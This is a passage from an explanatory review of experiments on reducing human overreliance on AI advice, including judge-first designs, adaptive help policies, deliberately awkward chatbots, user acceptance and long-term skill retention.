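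The software then compared this estimate with the AI's calibrated confidence. In a check with 30 people, Ma and colleagues looked at cases that only the person or only the AI had got right. The comparison correctly identified whether the person or the AI was right in 76.4% of these cases, against 66.7% for a rule of trusting the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70%.

In the main experiment, 289 people judged 20 further cases under one of five arrangements:

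| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's advice and confidence | 72.0% |
| AI's advice and both estimated chances | 75.8% |
| Judging first only where the person was likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| AI's recommendation hidden where the person was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Having people judge selected cases before seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy by nearly five percentage points over the ordinary confidence display, and no other arrangement had a statistically significant advantage over that display. People followed less wrong advice, with no detectable change in how much right advice they followed, as they should if a remedy for overreliance works. However, no group judged first on every case, so we can't tell from this experiment whether selecting cases worked better than requiring a first judgment every time. Each user also has to complete 20 cases without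 AI help and check her rules before the method can be used.

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained an algorithm to choose which kind of help to give. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. On each question, the software could show no advice, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

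The algorithm distinguished 64 situations, defined by the person's need for cognition, her knowledge at the start, her record on the exercise principle in question, the principle itself, and whether the AI was right. It learned from 142 people who had received the kinds of help more or less at random. To maximise accuracy, it kept a value *Q* for each kind of help in each situation and, after every recorded answer, updated it by

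*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*),

where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* is a small step. *Q* thus approaches the share of right answers that this kind of help produced in this situation, and the finished policy gives the help with the highest *Q*. The data were thin, with about 13 answers on average for each combination of situation and help.

In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants were more accurate under this policy than when they saw a recommendation and explanation every time. In the first, people high in need for cognition reached 75% accuracy, above the AI's 71%. In the second, people low in need for cognition reached 77%, above the AI's 73%. The policy worked mostly by withholding advice when the AI was wrong.

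No real system could do that, because it would have to identify which of its own recommendations were wrong. With only two sets of exercises to choose from, a system that could identify its errors could recommend the other set and never err. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the simplification is unrealistic. Their results show what selection could achieve with a perfect signal, and a confidence score would achieve less.

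Designers could also choose an arrangement based on the user's own habits. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people who followed a lot of bad advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. Personality questionnaires predicted this only weakly. Among people who got the mixture of arrangements under time pressure, judging first raised the overreliers' score on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%, but it slowed the others down without making them more accurate. This was an exploratory analysis of small groups, and the researchers did not test software that adapted to each person. Such software would also need some cases with known answers to identify the overreliers.

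Forcing a first judgment on only some cases may change how people behave on the others. Without time pressure, participants in Swaroop and colleagues' study relied more on bad advice shown with the puzzle if advice came that way only some of the time than if it always did. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) tested a button that made a language model harder to access on some topics and reminded people how their expertise compared with the model's. People consulted the model less on those topics, with little effect on their accuracy, but their use of it also changed markedly on topics without the button.

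### Ratings, continued use and workarounds

"Acceptance" covers how people rate a tool after a short study, whether they are willing to keep using it, and what they do once an employer requires it. A remedy can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

User ratings are the easiest measure of these costs to collect, and they show little resistance to the methods. Ma and colleagues' participants found judging first in selected cases more complex than seeing a plain confidence display, but their satisfaction and trust in the AI did not differ detectably between the two. The meal experiment gave much the same result for forcing functions in general.

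Evidence on continued use is weaker. Ma and colleagues also asked people whether they would use the system in future, and again found no detectable difference. But stating an intention takes no effort, so it is more informative to see what people do when getting help does. When Buçinca and colleagues put the AI's advice behind a button, people low in need for cognition clicked it 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in it. Those who skipped the button hadn't necessarily rejected the tool, but a hospital that bought it for them would get little use out of it. These choices also came from a single session, so they can't show whether people would still use the tool after a month.

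People can also comply with a requirement in a way that defeats its purpose. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with an ordinary chatbot, with no chatbot, and with six chatbots that were deliberately awkward to use:

- One refused prompts of under 20 words and kept its replies to about half the length of the prompt.
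- One made users draft their own tentative response before it replied.
- One showed its reply only while users held down four keys, which occupied both hands.
- One showed its reply for 15 seconds at a time.
- One wrote a single sentence per turn.
- One replied only with questions.

The designers had expected people to pad short prompts, so the software rejected some kinds of repetition. One participant got round this by adding long strings of single letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies into new prompts. Both met the word count without doing the thinking it was supposed to encourage. Some physicians in the GPT-4 trial may have done something similar when they asked for a second opinion without supplying their own answers. If people find ways round a constraint within an hour, staff who face it every day will probably find more.

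People used the ordinary chatbot for about three minutes per paragraph, and all six awkward ones took longer. The minimum prompt length added 3.4 minutes and the questions added 3.0. On average, each of the six also took longer than writing the paragraph without a chatbot. Participants used each version only once, so practice would probably reduce the extra time. But a user who is in a hurry and has a choice would do better to write the paragraph without such a chatbot.

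### What people dislike

Chen and Gero's results suggest that people's dislike of forcing functions depends more on the kind of effort required than on the amount, so designers may not have to give up popularity for effectiveness. Drafting a response first took about as long as reading in 15-second bursts, but the bursts raised frustration by 7.5 points, compared with 2.3 for drafting. Participants complained most about effort that brought them nothing. One described writing 100 words to get 50 back as "not a good trade-off". Another already knew what to argue and found the questions frustrating because they supplied no supporting facts.

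Of the kinds of effort tested in this experiment, drafting a response first is the closest to judging first, and people disliked it least. It also gave them a greater sense of ownership than the ordinary chatbot did, but it did not significantly improve their memory of what they had written.

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, cite a study whose participants preferred automated help because it was easier, although it did less for their thinking. Their own design shows writers, as they type, how closely their text matches the AI's suggestions, without blocking them. In a trial with four students, it seemed to make them more aware of what they had reused, but this is too little evidence to tell whether it changes how people write.

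There is less evidence that people's liking for a remedy depends on how it affects their accuracy. Participants were not detectably more satisfied with Ma and colleagues' most accurate arrangement than with the less accurate confidence display. In Buçinca and colleagues' first experiment, trust rose with accuracy among people high in need for cognition, but it also tended to rise with overreliance. Users can hardly prefer a remedy for improving their accuracy if they can't see the improvement, and the participants who chose exercises rated the system before they learned how well they had done. Doctors might be more willing to make a first judgment if their hospital told them how many errors this step had prevented, but none of these experiments tested that.

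### Whether judging first preserves skill

Requiring people to judge before they see the AI's advice might be worth the extra time and effort even if it didn't make their immediate decisions more accurate. A doctor who sees the AI's answer before looking at each scan gets less practice at reading scans herself. If her skill declines, she will catch fewer of the AI's errors and cope badly when the system is unavailable. A required first judgment keeps her practising and leaves a record of her unaided accuracy that would show any decline.

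To test this argument, researchers would have to assign some professionals to judge first and others to see the advice first, for months or years, and test how well both groups perform without AI before and after. None of the experiments described here did this. Buçinca and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had not yet studied how always seeing a recommendation and explanation affects competence in the long term.

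Buçinca and colleagues measured learning within a single session by testing participants without AI at the end. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition did better on this test under a policy designed to promote learning than under the accuracy policy, but the second experiment did not repeat this result. The learning policy made no detectable difference to people high in need for cognition. In the second experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also followed more of the AI's mistakes with explanations alone. Support that improves learning may therefore leave people more likely to follow the AI's mistakes while they are learning.

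Zhi and colleagues found that people given 30 minutes remembered less of the documents if they had the chatbot from the start than if they never had it. They also describe an earlier experiment in which a language model's explanations of maths problems helped students most in a later test if the students had tried the problems first. However, the medical students who practised diagnosing lung cancer with an AI later did better without it than students who had never used one. All of these results concern people learning something new, whereas an experienced radiologist already has the skill and could lose it.

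The choice of scans for forced first judgments also depends on whether the aim is to prevent errors or to maintain the radiologist's skill. If she had to judge first only on the few scans where the AI is likely to be wrong, she would rarely practise on ordinary ones. To maintain her skill, a hospital could instead hide the AI's answer on a random sample of scans until she had recorded her own. If it did this for one scan in 20 and each first judgment took an extra 30 seconds, this would add 2.5 minutes per 100 scans.
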